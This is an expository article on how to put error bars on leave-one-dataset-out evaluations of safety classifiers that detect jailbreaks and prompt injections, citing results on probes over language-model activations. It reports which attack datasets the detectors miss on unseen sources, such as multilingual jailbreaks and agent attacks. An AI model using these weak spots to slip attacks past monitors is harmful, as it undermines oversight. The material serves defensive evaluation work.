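# Uncertainty Estimates for Leave-One-Dataset-Out Evaluation of Safety Classifiers

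## How leave-one-dataset-out evaluation works and what it has found

A safety classifier is a model that labels an AI system's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless, malicious or benign, or honest or deceptive. Companies use them on chatbots and AI agents to catch jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a language model past its safety training, and a prompt injection is a command hidden in an email, web page or other material that an agent handles for its user. Other safety classifiers look for lies or invented facts in a model's output.

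Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) tests how well a safety classifier handles unfamiliar data. The evaluator trains the classifier on all available datasets but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Evaluators then treat the average score as evidence that the classifier will work on data nobody has collected yet. Whether the average supports that conclusion depends on how uncertain it is, and it comes from a few dozen datasets at most.

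Many recent safety classifiers are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes from text as it produces a reply. A probe can be as simple as a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a score between 0 and 1. Probes add little computation because the language model computes the activations anyway.

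### Scores and error bars

A safety classifier scores each example and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by its operator. Recall is the share of malicious examples it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign examples it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random malicious example scores above a random benign one, so a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC measures only ranking, it can still be high on a new source when every prompt from that source, benign or malicious, scores above the threshold.

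Evaluators usually estimate these quantities with k-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the examples together, split them into k equal parts (often five), train a model on all but one part, and test it on the remaining part. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, so every example gets a score from a model that did not train on it.

A score measured on a finite number of examples varies from one batch to another, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent examples, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and for the mean of *n* independent numbers with standard deviation *s*, it is *s*/√*n*. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, which means that if the measurement were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. If a classifier flags 42.8% of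 400 malicious prompts, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the interval runs from about 38% to 48%. This interval applies only to recall on prompts drawn from the same source as those 400.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Cross-validation has a weakness when the examples come from several sources. Suppose a benchmark has four datasets of 1,000 prompts each. Two contain emails. One of these has only benign office mail, and every message begins with "From:". The other has only malicious mail with planted commands, and every message begins with "Subject:". The remaining two datasets contain chat questions. One has only benign trivia questions, typed in lower case, and the other has only malicious requests for dangerous instructions, typed with normal capitals. Suppose also that a classifier has learned only these four formatting patterns.

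Under 5-fold cross-validation, each fold contains about 200 prompts from every source, and the training data contains the other 800 or so. The classifier can match each prompt to its source, assign that source's label, and score 100% without learning anything about harm. If the training data excludes the malicious emails, the only emails left in it are benign, so the classifier will probably treat the malicious ones as office mail and catch none of them. If the training data excludes the office mail instead, the classifier will probably flag every office email.

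LODO builds this second kind of test into the evaluation:

1. Collect K labelled datasets D₁, …, D_K, each from a different source.
2. Set one of them, Dᵢ, aside and train the classifier on the other K − 1. Call the result f₋ᵢ.
3. Run f₋ᵢ on Dᵢ and compute a metric M, such as accuracy or AUC.
4. Put Dᵢ back, set the next dataset aside, and train again from scratch.

In symbols,

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ), for i = 1, …, K.

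Each round of leave-one-dataset-out evaluation is called a fold. With K datasets, the procedure produces K held-out scores, each from a different trained model. None of these is exactly the model a company would ship, because that model would be trained on all K datasets.

Many safety datasets contain only one class, which limits the choice of metric. AUC compares malicious examples with benign ones, so it is undefined for a dataset that contains only attacks. Accuracy is still defined, but it equals recall on an all-malicious dataset and one minus the false positive rate on an all-benign dataset. Evaluators who want a single AUC therefore often pool the held-out predictions from all folds and compute one score. The alternative is a macro-average, which gives each dataset equal weight.

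### The gap on prompt-attack detectors

The protocol is older than its use in AI safety. Researchers in domain generalization, the study of models that must work on data from new sources, call it leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied it to detectors of malicious prompts and measured how much ordinary cross-validation overstates their performance.

The benchmark consists of 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin capped most datasets at 10,000 prompts and merged the smallest, Gandalf (114 prompts), into Mosscap, because both collect attempts to extract a secret password under the same system prompt. That leaves 17 datasets for LODO, of which six are entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed. The main classifier is a logistic regression on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open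 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, at the final token of the user's message.

This probe reached an AUC of 0.996 under 5-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the sources provide. Its pooled AUC under LODO was 0.912. This means the probe scores a random malicious prompt below a random benign one in about 1 of 11 pairs under LODO, compared with about 1 of 250 under cross-validation.

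Fomin repeated the comparison on three more language models, choosing the layer separately for each:

| Language model | AUC, 5-fold cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(Fomin gives the gap in the last row as 16.5 points, but the two AUCs differ by 16.9.) The four models have nearly the same cross-validated AUC, but under LODO their AUCs differ by as much as nine points. Cross-validated AUC would therefore have been almost no help in choosing between them.

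The six sources with official test sets allow a closer comparison of accuracy on new prompts from each source when that source is included in training and when it is left out. Leaving the source out reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 69.1% on Jayavibhav, a mixed set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Accuracy also fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on Mosscap, from 95.8% to 77.8% on Qualifire, and from 99.2% to 82.6% on the Enron emails. The drops were small on SafeGuard, from 97.9% to 96.7%, and Deepset, from 80.2% to 77.7%. The two figures for each source come from different samples of prompts, which makes the comparison slightly less exact but could hardly explain a 20-point drop.

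The full list of held-out accuracies, for the Llama-3.1-8B probe at a threshold of 0.5, shows how much an average conceals:

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Prompts | Malicious | Accuracy under LODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Commands embedded in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% |
| Deepset | Prompt injections and ordinary prompts | 546 | 37% | 77.7% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, ordinary prompts | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% |
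| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, ordinary prompts | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation and ordinary prompts | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly role-play jailbreaks | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 520 | 100% | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 400 | 100% | 42.8% |
| InjecAgent | Commands planted in tool responses | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% |
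| LLMail | Commands planted in email bodies | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% |
| Mosscap (with Gandalf) | Password extraction | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied user prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% |
| Enron | Office email | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% |
| OpenOrca | Ordinary instructions | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% |
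| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% |

The macro-average is 80.6%, and weighting each dataset by its size gives 81.8%. Neither average describes a typical dataset very well, because scores range from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly. The type of attack is a poor predictor of a dataset's score. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but their scores differ by 48 points. A good score on one language model also does not guarantee a good score on another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

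Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the fixed threshold. Fomin found that the best threshold for each held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. A probe can therefore rank prompts from a new source fairly well and still have low accuracy, because all its scores there have shifted up or down. This shift is a real failure for a deployed monitor, since the operator has no labels from the new source with which to find a better threshold. But accuracy doesn't distinguish it from a failure to tell attacks from ordinary prompts.

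### Source or harm

The gap could be due to probes matching sources, as in the example of the four datasets, because the activations contain information about the source. Fomin trained a second classifier on the same activations to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the source fully determines the label. But on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is nearly all malicious, the source does not determine the label, and accuracy was still 12.5 points higher under cross-validation than under LODO.

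In one analysis, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into more interpretable features, and identified 14 influential features whose weight in the classifier depended on particular datasets being present. Deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Several standard remedies for source-dependence failed to close it.

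Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *False Sense of Security*. They had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts to remove the harm but keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe that responds to harm should classify the rewritten prompts as benign. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on malicious prompts from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca was 20.6% accurate on the rewritten prompts, flagging nearly four in five as malicious. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when the researchers paraphrased the same harmless content to break up the familiar phrasing. The probes also responded to vocabulary, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

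The same researchers also tested probes on unseen datasets, using a simpler design than LODO in which the same three datasets were always held out. They trained each probe on Alpaca and one of two malicious datasets (BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions), then tested it on Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench. Across seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy on familiar sources was at least 98.8%. Wang and colleagues report a drop of 15 to 99 percentage points on unseen data, but their detailed results show a much larger drop on malicious data than on benign data. On Dolly, which is benign and much like Alpaca, the probes lost only 4 to 21 points. They lost 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, where some probes detected almost none of the malicious prompts.

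Training on only two datasets makes the test harsh. On Llama-3.1-8B, the better of the two training mixes gave a recall of 29.0% on HarmBench and 41.7% on AdvBench. Fomin's probe on the same language model, trained on 16 datasets at a time, had a recall of 42.8% and 90.8%, respectively. The comparison is loose because the studies also differ in other respects, including the type of classifier and the number of prompts, but it suggests that more varied training data helps a good deal on some unseen datasets and much less on others.

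### How common the design is, and how much the answer varies

Evaluators of safety classifiers now hold out whole datasets fairly often, and performance does not always collapse on them. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences against jailbreaks in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. They trained their own classifiers on 18 datasets and held out nine others, in one fixed split. Their best classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa, had an AUC of 0.996 on familiar datasets and 0.976 on unseen ones, and its recall fell from 96.3% to 91.0%. Recall fell further for a related model, BERT, from 91.7% to 74.7%, and for a random forest that used single words, from 61.8% to 39.6%.

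These losses are far smaller than those Wang and colleagues reported, and for the better models they are also smaller than Fomin's. The studies used different classifiers and left out different datasets. The unseen portion here contained only 376 malicious prompts, including popular role-play jailbreaks whose style may well have been present in training. Zizzo and colleagues leave open whether the public datasets represent the diversity of jailbreaks well enough, and simple classifiers suffice, or the field lacks the data to show where such classifiers fail. A single split cannot settle this because its result depends heavily on which datasets the evaluator left out.

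Rotating the held-out dataset removes that arbitrariness, and full LODO has been used for several kinds of detector. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, ran it over 16 public benchmarks for a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks. The detector did far worse on one benchmark, built around role-play, than it did on average on the rest. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) applies LODO to detectors of hallucination, meaning invented facts in a model's answers, with only four datasets. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used it to compare versions of a probe. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify it, and reported gains of up to about 4 AUC points, averaged over nine datasets that contain attacks. Uncertainty matters most in comparisons like this. On Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction added about ten points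 on each of two datasets and almost nothing where the probe was already near its ceiling, so the average gain depends a good deal on which nine datasets were used.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) extended Fomin's benchmark from 18 datasets to 29 and ran LODO on all of them with the same language model and layer. Scores were again lower under LODO than under cross-validation. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 under cross-validation, while five probe designs averaged between 0.81 and 0.92 under LODO. The study is the most relevant case here because the 11 added datasets provide a small test of whether the earlier scores predicted performance on new datasets.

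The linear probe's accuracy was above 90% on eight of the 11 datasets, but only 21.7% on AgentDojo, 7.3% on xLAM and 0.4% on APIGen-MT. AgentDojo is a set of attacks on AI agents at work. xLAM and APIGen-MT consist of harmless requests in which a model uses software tools, and the probe flagged nearly all of them. These three scores could not have been predicted from the range of Fomin's 17 scores, which ran from 42.8% to 99.6%. The comparison is imperfect because each probe now trained on 28 datasets, and some of the old scores changed too. Accuracy on OpenOrca, for example, fell from 98.0% to 60.9%.

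The 17 accuracies in Fomin's macro-average have a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points, so the textbook formula gives a standard error of 4.0 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 88%. None of the 11 new scores falls inside that interval, although their mean, 73.2%, just does. These results don't contradict the interval, because it estimates the average and not the score on any single dataset. But the formula also assumes 17 independent draws from some population of datasets, whereas these scores come from models that share most of their training data and were tested on whatever datasets had been published. It is therefore unclear how far the 17 scores can be trusted as evidence about an 18th dataset.

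## What the average over held-out datasets estimates

Fomin's macro-average of 80.6% is exact for the 17 models and 17 collections of prompts it summarizes. It is uncertain only as an estimate of something else. A researcher comparing two ways of building a probe wants to know how well each tends to work on new data. A company about to deploy a probe wants to know how well that one probe will work, and its security team may care mostly about the worst case. Estimates of these quantities need different error bars, and the average is a poor estimate of some of them even with an error bar.

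### Four target quantities

Each dataset Dᵢ is a finite sample from a source Pᵢ. For Mosscap, the source is everything people might type when trying to extract its password. Let m(f, P) be the score a classifier f would get on an unlimited supply of examples from P. As before, f₋ᵢ is the model from the fold that leaves out Dᵢ. The final model, f_K, is trained on all K datasets.

The narrowest quantity the average can estimate is the true average score of these K fold models on these K sources:

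fold average = (1/K) Σᵢ m(f₋ᵢ, Pᵢ).

The measured average differs from this value only because the test sets are finite. The formula includes no other source of uncertainty, so an interval for the fold average does not cover performance on an 18th dataset.

To go further, an evaluator has to assume that the K sources are random draws from some population of sources and that the next source, P, is another draw. The expected score of the training procedure is then

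procedure average = E[m(f_K, P)],

where E averages over possible new sources and over possible sets of K training datasets. This number describes a recipe, such as logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B with K datasets to learn from. A company that has already trained its probe would rather keep its own K datasets fixed and average over new sources only:

final-model average = E[m(f_K, P) | D₁, …, D_K].

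The probe's score on the next source will differ from that average, so an interval for that score has to be wider than an interval for the average.

The worst case needs a class C of sources, which the evaluator has to spell out:

worst score = minimum of m(f_K, P) over all sources P in C.

No average estimates worst-case performance. The lowest held-out score gives only a rough ceiling on it, since scores on some datasets later added to Fomin's benchmark were far lower. Group DRO, a training method Fomin discusses, minimizes the worst loss over groups of examples, but only groups already present in the training data. If C includes whatever an attacker might write after studying the classifier, published datasets cannot represent it. Fomin also cautions that LODO measures shifts between static datasets, not resistance to attackers who adapt.

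### Variation between datasets and within them

Under the assumption of random sources, chance enters at two levels. A source comes from the population, and then nᵢ examples come from that source. The held-out score is

Yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ.

Here μ is the mean over the population of sources. The dataset effect uᵢ is how much easier or harder source i is than average for a model that has not seen it, and its variance τ² is the between-dataset variance. The last term, eᵢ, is test-set noise. For accuracy, its variance is p(1 − p)/nᵢ, where p is the true accuracy on that source.

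In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) used a similar structure to simulate clustered data, in which members of one household or school resemble each other. They compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that holds out whole clusters. With 10 clusters, ordinary cross-validation gave only slightly lower error estimates when the features varied freely within each cluster. Its estimates were often much too low when a feature had the same value throughout a cluster. Safety datasets are closer to the second case, since a dataset often has a single format and a single label.

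Fomin's scores vary far more between datasets than they would from sampling error within each test set. The 17 accuracies have a variance of about 269 squared points (16.4²), while the test-set variances p(1 − p)/nᵢ average only 0.9 squared points, less than half a percent of that. Doubling the size of every test set would therefore barely change the uncertainty about μ, and reducing it would require more datasets.

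This also explains why one interval in Fomin's results is very narrow. The pooled AUC of 0.912 has a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915, computed with DeLong's method, a standard formula for how much an AUC varies with the sample of examples. The formula treats the datasets and the trained models as fixed, which is reasonable for a quantity like the fold average but makes the interval far too narrow for performance on new sources.

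uᵢ also includes variation from two other causes. One is the training set, because f₋ᵢ was trained on one particular group of datasets, and a different group would have given a different score on the same source. This effect can be large, as shown by the drop in accuracy on OpenOrca after the benchmark gained 11 datasets. LODO produces only one score per source, so it cannot show whether a low score comes from a hard source or from a training set that happened to suit it poorly.

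The other is the random seed, which determines, for example, a neural network's starting weights. Its effect is easier to isolate because the evaluator can retrain with several seeds. Fomin's logistic regression gives the same result every time. But Fomin also tried domain-adversarial training, which penalizes a network for encoding the source of a prompt, and found no setting that both raised average accuracy and stayed stable across seeds.

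### The training procedure or the final model

If the sources are independent draws, the LODO average is an unbiased estimate of the procedure average for K − 1 datasets. Each fold trains on K − 1 random datasets and tests on another random one, which is the experiment that defines E[m(f_{K−1}, P)]. Each fold's score therefore has that expectation, and so does the mean of the scores, however strongly they are correlated. Geras and Sutton's *Multiple-source cross-validation* (2013) gave the first theoretical analysis of this design, and *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) studies a related target, the error on a new observation whose source is unknown.

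Evidence from medicine supports this result fairly well. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) tested four types of classifier on 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. Ordinary cross-validation systematically overestimated performance at a new source. Holding out whole sources gave estimates with almost no bias, though they varied more.

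A company with a finished probe wants the final-model average, and cross-validation is worse at estimating that. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, studied the problem for individual examples from a single distribution. They distinguish two errors. Err_XY is the true error of the model fitted to the data at hand, with features X and outcomes Y. Err is the average of that error over all training sets of the same size. For linear regression by ordinary least squares, with Gaussian noise of constant variance and squared-error loss, they proved that

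CV estimate ⟂ Err_XY | X.

In words, once the features are given, the cross-validated estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the fitted model.

The proof uses the classical result that, in least squares with Gaussian noise, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals, the part of the outcomes they don't explain. The model's true error depends only on the coefficients, while the cross-validated estimate depends only on the residuals. The estimate therefore doesn't reflect whether the coefficients happened to turn out well or badly. Bates and colleagues point out the odd consequence that someone could repeat the experiment with the same features and fresh noise, cross-validate on the new data, and get an equally good estimate of the old model's error.

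The cost appears in the mean squared error:

E[(CV − Err_XY)²] = E[(CV − Err_X)²] + E[var(Err_XY | X)],

where Err_X averages over outcomes but keeps the features fixed. The last term cannot be negative, so cross-validation is at least as accurate for Err_X as for Err_XY. When the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, Err_X nearly coincides with Err, and the correlation between the estimate and Err_XY goes to zero. It was below 1% in a simulation with 100 examples and 20 features. With a fixed number of features and ever more data, the distinction stops mattering, because the differences between these errors become negligible next to the noise in the estimate.

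The theorem does not carry over to LODO, because Fomin's probe is a regularized logistic regression on 4,096 activations, the metric is accuracy or AUC, and the units are 17 very different datasets. The unbiasedness argument does carry over if the sources are random. The weak link between the estimate and the model in hand carries over only by analogy, but it is still worrying. Each fold model shares 16 of the final model's 17 datasets, but that overlap does not guarantee that the average reflects the final model. In 10-fold cross-validation, each fold model shares 90% of the final model's data, and the estimate can still be uninformative about whether that model happened to turn out better or worse than usual. Regularization helps a little. When Bates and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients, the correlation rose to as much as 15%.

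Hornung and colleagues treat the distinction as less important. They expect one fitted model's error to be similar to the procedure's error, because the procedure's error is an average over such models. This is reasonable when training sets of the same size produce similar models. The drop on OpenOrca suggests that a few dozen datasets may not be enough to ensure this, although such changes may partly cancel across sources. An interval for a finished probe should therefore be wider than one for the procedure that produced it.

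Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, chose another target, the k-fold test error. It is the average true error of the k models fitted during cross-validation, each on fresh examples. The counterpart for LODO is

(1/K) Σᵢ E[m(f₋ᵢ, P) | all datasets except Dᵢ].

This target differs from the fold average in evaluating every fold model on a new source, and from the procedure average in keeping the fold models fixed. The seed is also fixed, because the results of Bayle and colleagues are conditional on any randomness in training. The estimate follows this target somewhat better, with a correlation of 8.5% in the simulation by Bates and colleagues. The target is also mathematically convenient for building intervals. But nobody deploys the K fold models, so an interval for their average error answers neither the researcher's question nor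 the company's.

### Training on one dataset fewer

More training data usually helps, and each fold model is trained on one dataset fewer than the final model. The LODO average therefore tends to underestimate the final model's performance, by E[m(f_K, P)] − E[m(f_{K−1}, P)]. In ordinary cross-validation, an evaluator can reduce this bias by using more folds. LODO already has as many folds as datasets, so reducing the bias requires collecting more datasets.

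The bias arises because each fold's model is trained on 16 datasets, while the model used on a new dataset will be trained on all 17. Leaving HarmBench out of its own fold doesn't cause this bias, because a new dataset would also be absent from the training data. One more training dataset will often make little difference, but the datasets vary greatly in size. BIPIA supplies about 29% of the malicious prompts in Fomin's benchmark, so the model in the fold without it is trained on far fewer attacks.

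Fomin also held out entire categories of attack, which gives some idea of how much a related dataset can matter. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when AdvBench and HarmBench were both missing from training. But accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also missing. More training data can therefore lower accuracy on a particular source, and there is no reliable formula for correcting the average. Leinonen and colleagues found near-zero bias with only five sources, which suggests that the correction would often be small. However, their hospitals all recorded the same kind of signal, whereas safety datasets range from office email to planted tool responses.

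### Averaging unlike scores

The choice of metric also changes what is estimated. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that a score on pooled records gives more weight to groups with more records. Pooled accuracy estimates performance on traffic mixed in the same proportions as the benchmark, which are fairly arbitrary. Fomin used about 10,000 of Mosscap's 224,000 prompts. If all of them had been included, Mosscap would have made up 70% of the benchmark, and pooled accuracy would mostly have measured how well password extraction is detected. The macro-average avoids this and fits the two-level model, in which each source counts as one draw.

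Fomin's macro-average combines different quantities. Recall averages 73.2% on the six all-malicious datasets, and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) averages 93.5% on the five all-benign ones. The overall figure therefore depends on how many datasets of each kind the evaluator included. Adding five more benign datasets with the same scores would raise the macro-average from 80.6% to 83.5% without any change in the classifier.

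Recall and specificity also move in opposite directions when the threshold changes. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the false positive rate on benign prompts from 6.8% to 3.7%, but also reduced jailbreak detection from 71.2% to 59.5%. The standard deviation is 21 points among the six recalls and 7 points among the five specificities, so a single μ and τ² describe neither group. Separate averages for recall and specificity, each with its own error bar, are more informative. Mixed datasets can contribute to both averages, which would give Fomin 12 recalls and 11 specificities.

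### Pooled AUC and a shared set of benign prompts

Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010), describe two ways to calculate AUC under cross-validation. One is to compute an AUC in each fold and average the results. The other is to pool the scores from all folds and compute a single AUC, which makes sense only if a score of 0.6 means the same thing in every fold.

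Suppose one fold's model gives a malicious prompt 0.9 and a benign one 0.6, while another fold's model gives 0.4 and 0.1. Each model ranks its own prompts perfectly, so the average AUC is 1. In the combined list, the malicious prompt at 0.4 ranks below the benign one at 0.6, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. Forman and Scholz found a similar discrepancy in a real text-classification task. Four folds had AUCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, averaging 92%, but the pooled AUC was 80%. Those folds were random parts of a single dataset, and the folds under LODO differ far more.

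The pooled AUC under LODO is a weighted average,

pooled AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the probability that a malicious prompt from Dᵢ, scored by f₋ᵢ, ranks above a benign prompt from Dⱼ, scored by f₋ⱼ. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of all malicious–benign pairs that come from those two datasets. Only the terms with i = j compare two scores from the same model. By Fomin's prompt counts, they make up about 2% of the pairs. The other 98% compare scores from different models, whereas a deployed classifier would score every prompt itself. Pooled AUC therefore does not correspond to any of the four target quantities.

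The distortion often makes classifiers look worse. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports a strong negative bias in pooled AUC estimates, and *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) explains one cause. Removing a malicious test set leaves fewer malicious examples in training, so the model gives lower scores to the malicious prompts it is then tested on. In Fomin's benchmark, 41% of the remaining prompts are malicious when Mosscap is left out, compared with 52% when Dolly is left out. Fomin's logistic regression gives the two classes equal total weight, which should remove most of this effect but not score shifts with other causes.

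*Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) gives an idea of the possible size. The study classifies readers as native or non-native from their eye movements, and each reader has a single label, like a single-class dataset. With shuffled labels there is nothing to learn, so the AUC should be 0.5. The pooled AUC averaged 0.41 with unbalanced folds and 0.48 to 0.49 with class-balanced ones. A LODO evaluator cannot balance a fold that contains only attacks.

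Pooling can also make a classifier look better than it is. When Fomin's probe ranked prompts from the same dataset, its AUCs on the six mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. An email with a planted command is probably harder to tell from a clean email than from a trivia question, and most pairs in the pooled AUC are of the easier kind, with prompts from different datasets.

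Forman and Scholz recommend averaging the AUCs of the separate folds, but only the six mixed datasets among Fomin's 17 have one. David and Fomin get around this by ranking the malicious prompts from each dataset against the same fixed set B of benign prompts:

shared-benign AUCᵢ = P(malicious prompt from Dᵢ scores above benign prompt from B).

Nine of David and Fomin's 13 datasets contain attacks and therefore have a shared-benign AUC, while only four contain both classes and have an ordinary AUC. David and Fomin average the nine shared-benign AUCs with equal weight, which gives a ranking measure with one value per source of attacks, as the two-level model requires.

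David and Fomin caution that scores are still offset between folds, so they trust differences between two versions of a probe more than the absolute values. An evaluator could avoid the offsets by keeping B out of training in every fold and scoring it with each fold's own model, but this would leave less benign data for training. Even then, the benign prompts would be the same in every fold, so the metric would miss false alarms on a new benign source, such as the harmless tool-use requests in xLAM.

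Holding out one malicious and one benign dataset together would test a single model on both. This is the dataset version of leave-pair-out cross-validation, which holds out one positive and one negative example at a time. Fomin's six all-malicious and five all-benign datasets would require 30 such models, each trained on two fewer datasets than the final model. This would be practical because a logistic regression takes only minutes per fold, but the 30 AUCs would still come from only 11 datasets.

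## Why scores from different folds are correlated

Under LODO with K datasets, any two fold models share K − 2 of their K − 1 training datasets. In Fomin's benchmark, the model tested on Enron and the model tested on Dolly share 15 of their 16 training datasets. The first also trained on Dolly and the second on Enron, so each fold's test set is part of the other's training set.

This overlap makes the held-out scores correlated. Suppose the whole evaluation were repeated many times, each time with 17 new datasets from the same population. In one repetition, a dataset full of wrong labels might lower most scores by damaging the 16 models trained on it. An unusually varied dataset might raise most scores in another. Scores from the same repetition would therefore tend to rise and fall together. The covariance of two scores measures this tendency. It is the average, over repetitions, of the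 product of the two scores' deviations from their means.

The covariance can also be negative, because each dataset is a test set in one fold and training data in all the others. A dataset with unusual attacks may get a low score when held out but still improve the models trained on it. HarmBench may be an example, since it had the lowest score in Fomin's benchmark but probably helped the probe detect similar requests in AdvBench. BIPIA, by contrast, had a low score and may also have made the probe worse on LLMail.

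Correlation between fold scores changes how much their average varies across repetitions. An error bar for the procedure average should include that variation, but one for the fold average should not, because the datasets and models are held fixed there.

### Three parts of the variance

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what the overlap does in ordinary cross-validation, with *n* independent examples in K blocks of *m* examples each. Three numbers are enough to describe how the held-out errors vary:

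- σ² is the variance of a single error.
- ω is the covariance between two errors in the same block, which come from the same model.
- γ is the covariance between two errors in different blocks, which come from different models with overlapping training data.

The variance of the cross-validated average is

σ²/*n* + ((*m* − 1)/*n*) ω + ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) γ.

The usual formula includes only σ²/*n*. With 1,000 examples and 10 blocks, the multipliers of σ², ω and γ are 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9. A γ 1/900 as large as σ² therefore adds as much variance as the usual formula gives in total.

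Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula based only on the held-out errors of one cross-validation run can estimate this variance without bias for every distribution. They first show that such a formula would have to be a weighted sum of squares and products of errors. The expected product of two errors is their covariance plus μ², where μ is the mean error. The weighted sum therefore has expectation

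a₁(σ² + μ²) + a₂(ω + μ²) + a₃(γ + μ²),

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the total weights on each kind of product. To match the true variance, the weights have to be 1/*n*, (*m* − 1)/*n* and (*n* − *m*)/*n*, which add up to 1. But the μ² terms cancel only if the weights add up to 0, so no choice of weights works.

The theorem still applies when cross-validation is repeated with new random blocks, because every run reuses the same examples. LODO cannot be repeated this way, since there is only one way to leave out each dataset once.

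Bengio and Grandvalet also measured the three parts of the variance in simulations of linear regression with 30 features and 10 folds. Without outliers, γ mattered mostly in small samples. When they drew about 5% of the inputs from a distribution with 100 times the variance, γ contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 examples per parameter. Safety datasets probably resemble the second case more, because a single unusual dataset can change the fitted model considerably.

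### One dataset per fold

In LODO, each dataset can count as one observation, with its held-out score as a single number. Then *m* = 1 and ω drops out, but the theorem still holds. *Model validation in machine learning* points out that leaving out one observation at a time takes more computation but does not remove the dependence between folds.

Suppose the scores Y₁, …, Y_K all have mean μ and variance *s*², and every pair has covariance *c*. The variance of their average Ȳ combines K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

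Var(Ȳ) = [K*s*² + K(K − 1)*c*]/K² = (*s*² − *c*)/K + *c*.

The usual estimate divides the sample variance of the scores by K. The sum of squared deviations is

Σᵢ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)² = ΣᵢYᵢ² − KȲ².

The first term on the right has expectation K(*s*² + μ²), and the second has expectation K(Var(Ȳ) + μ²) = *s*² − *c* + K*c* + Kμ². Subtracting gives (K − 1)(*s*² − *c*). Dividing by K − 1 and then by K gives

E[usual estimate] = (*s*² − *c*)/K.

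The usual estimate is therefore too small by exactly *c*.

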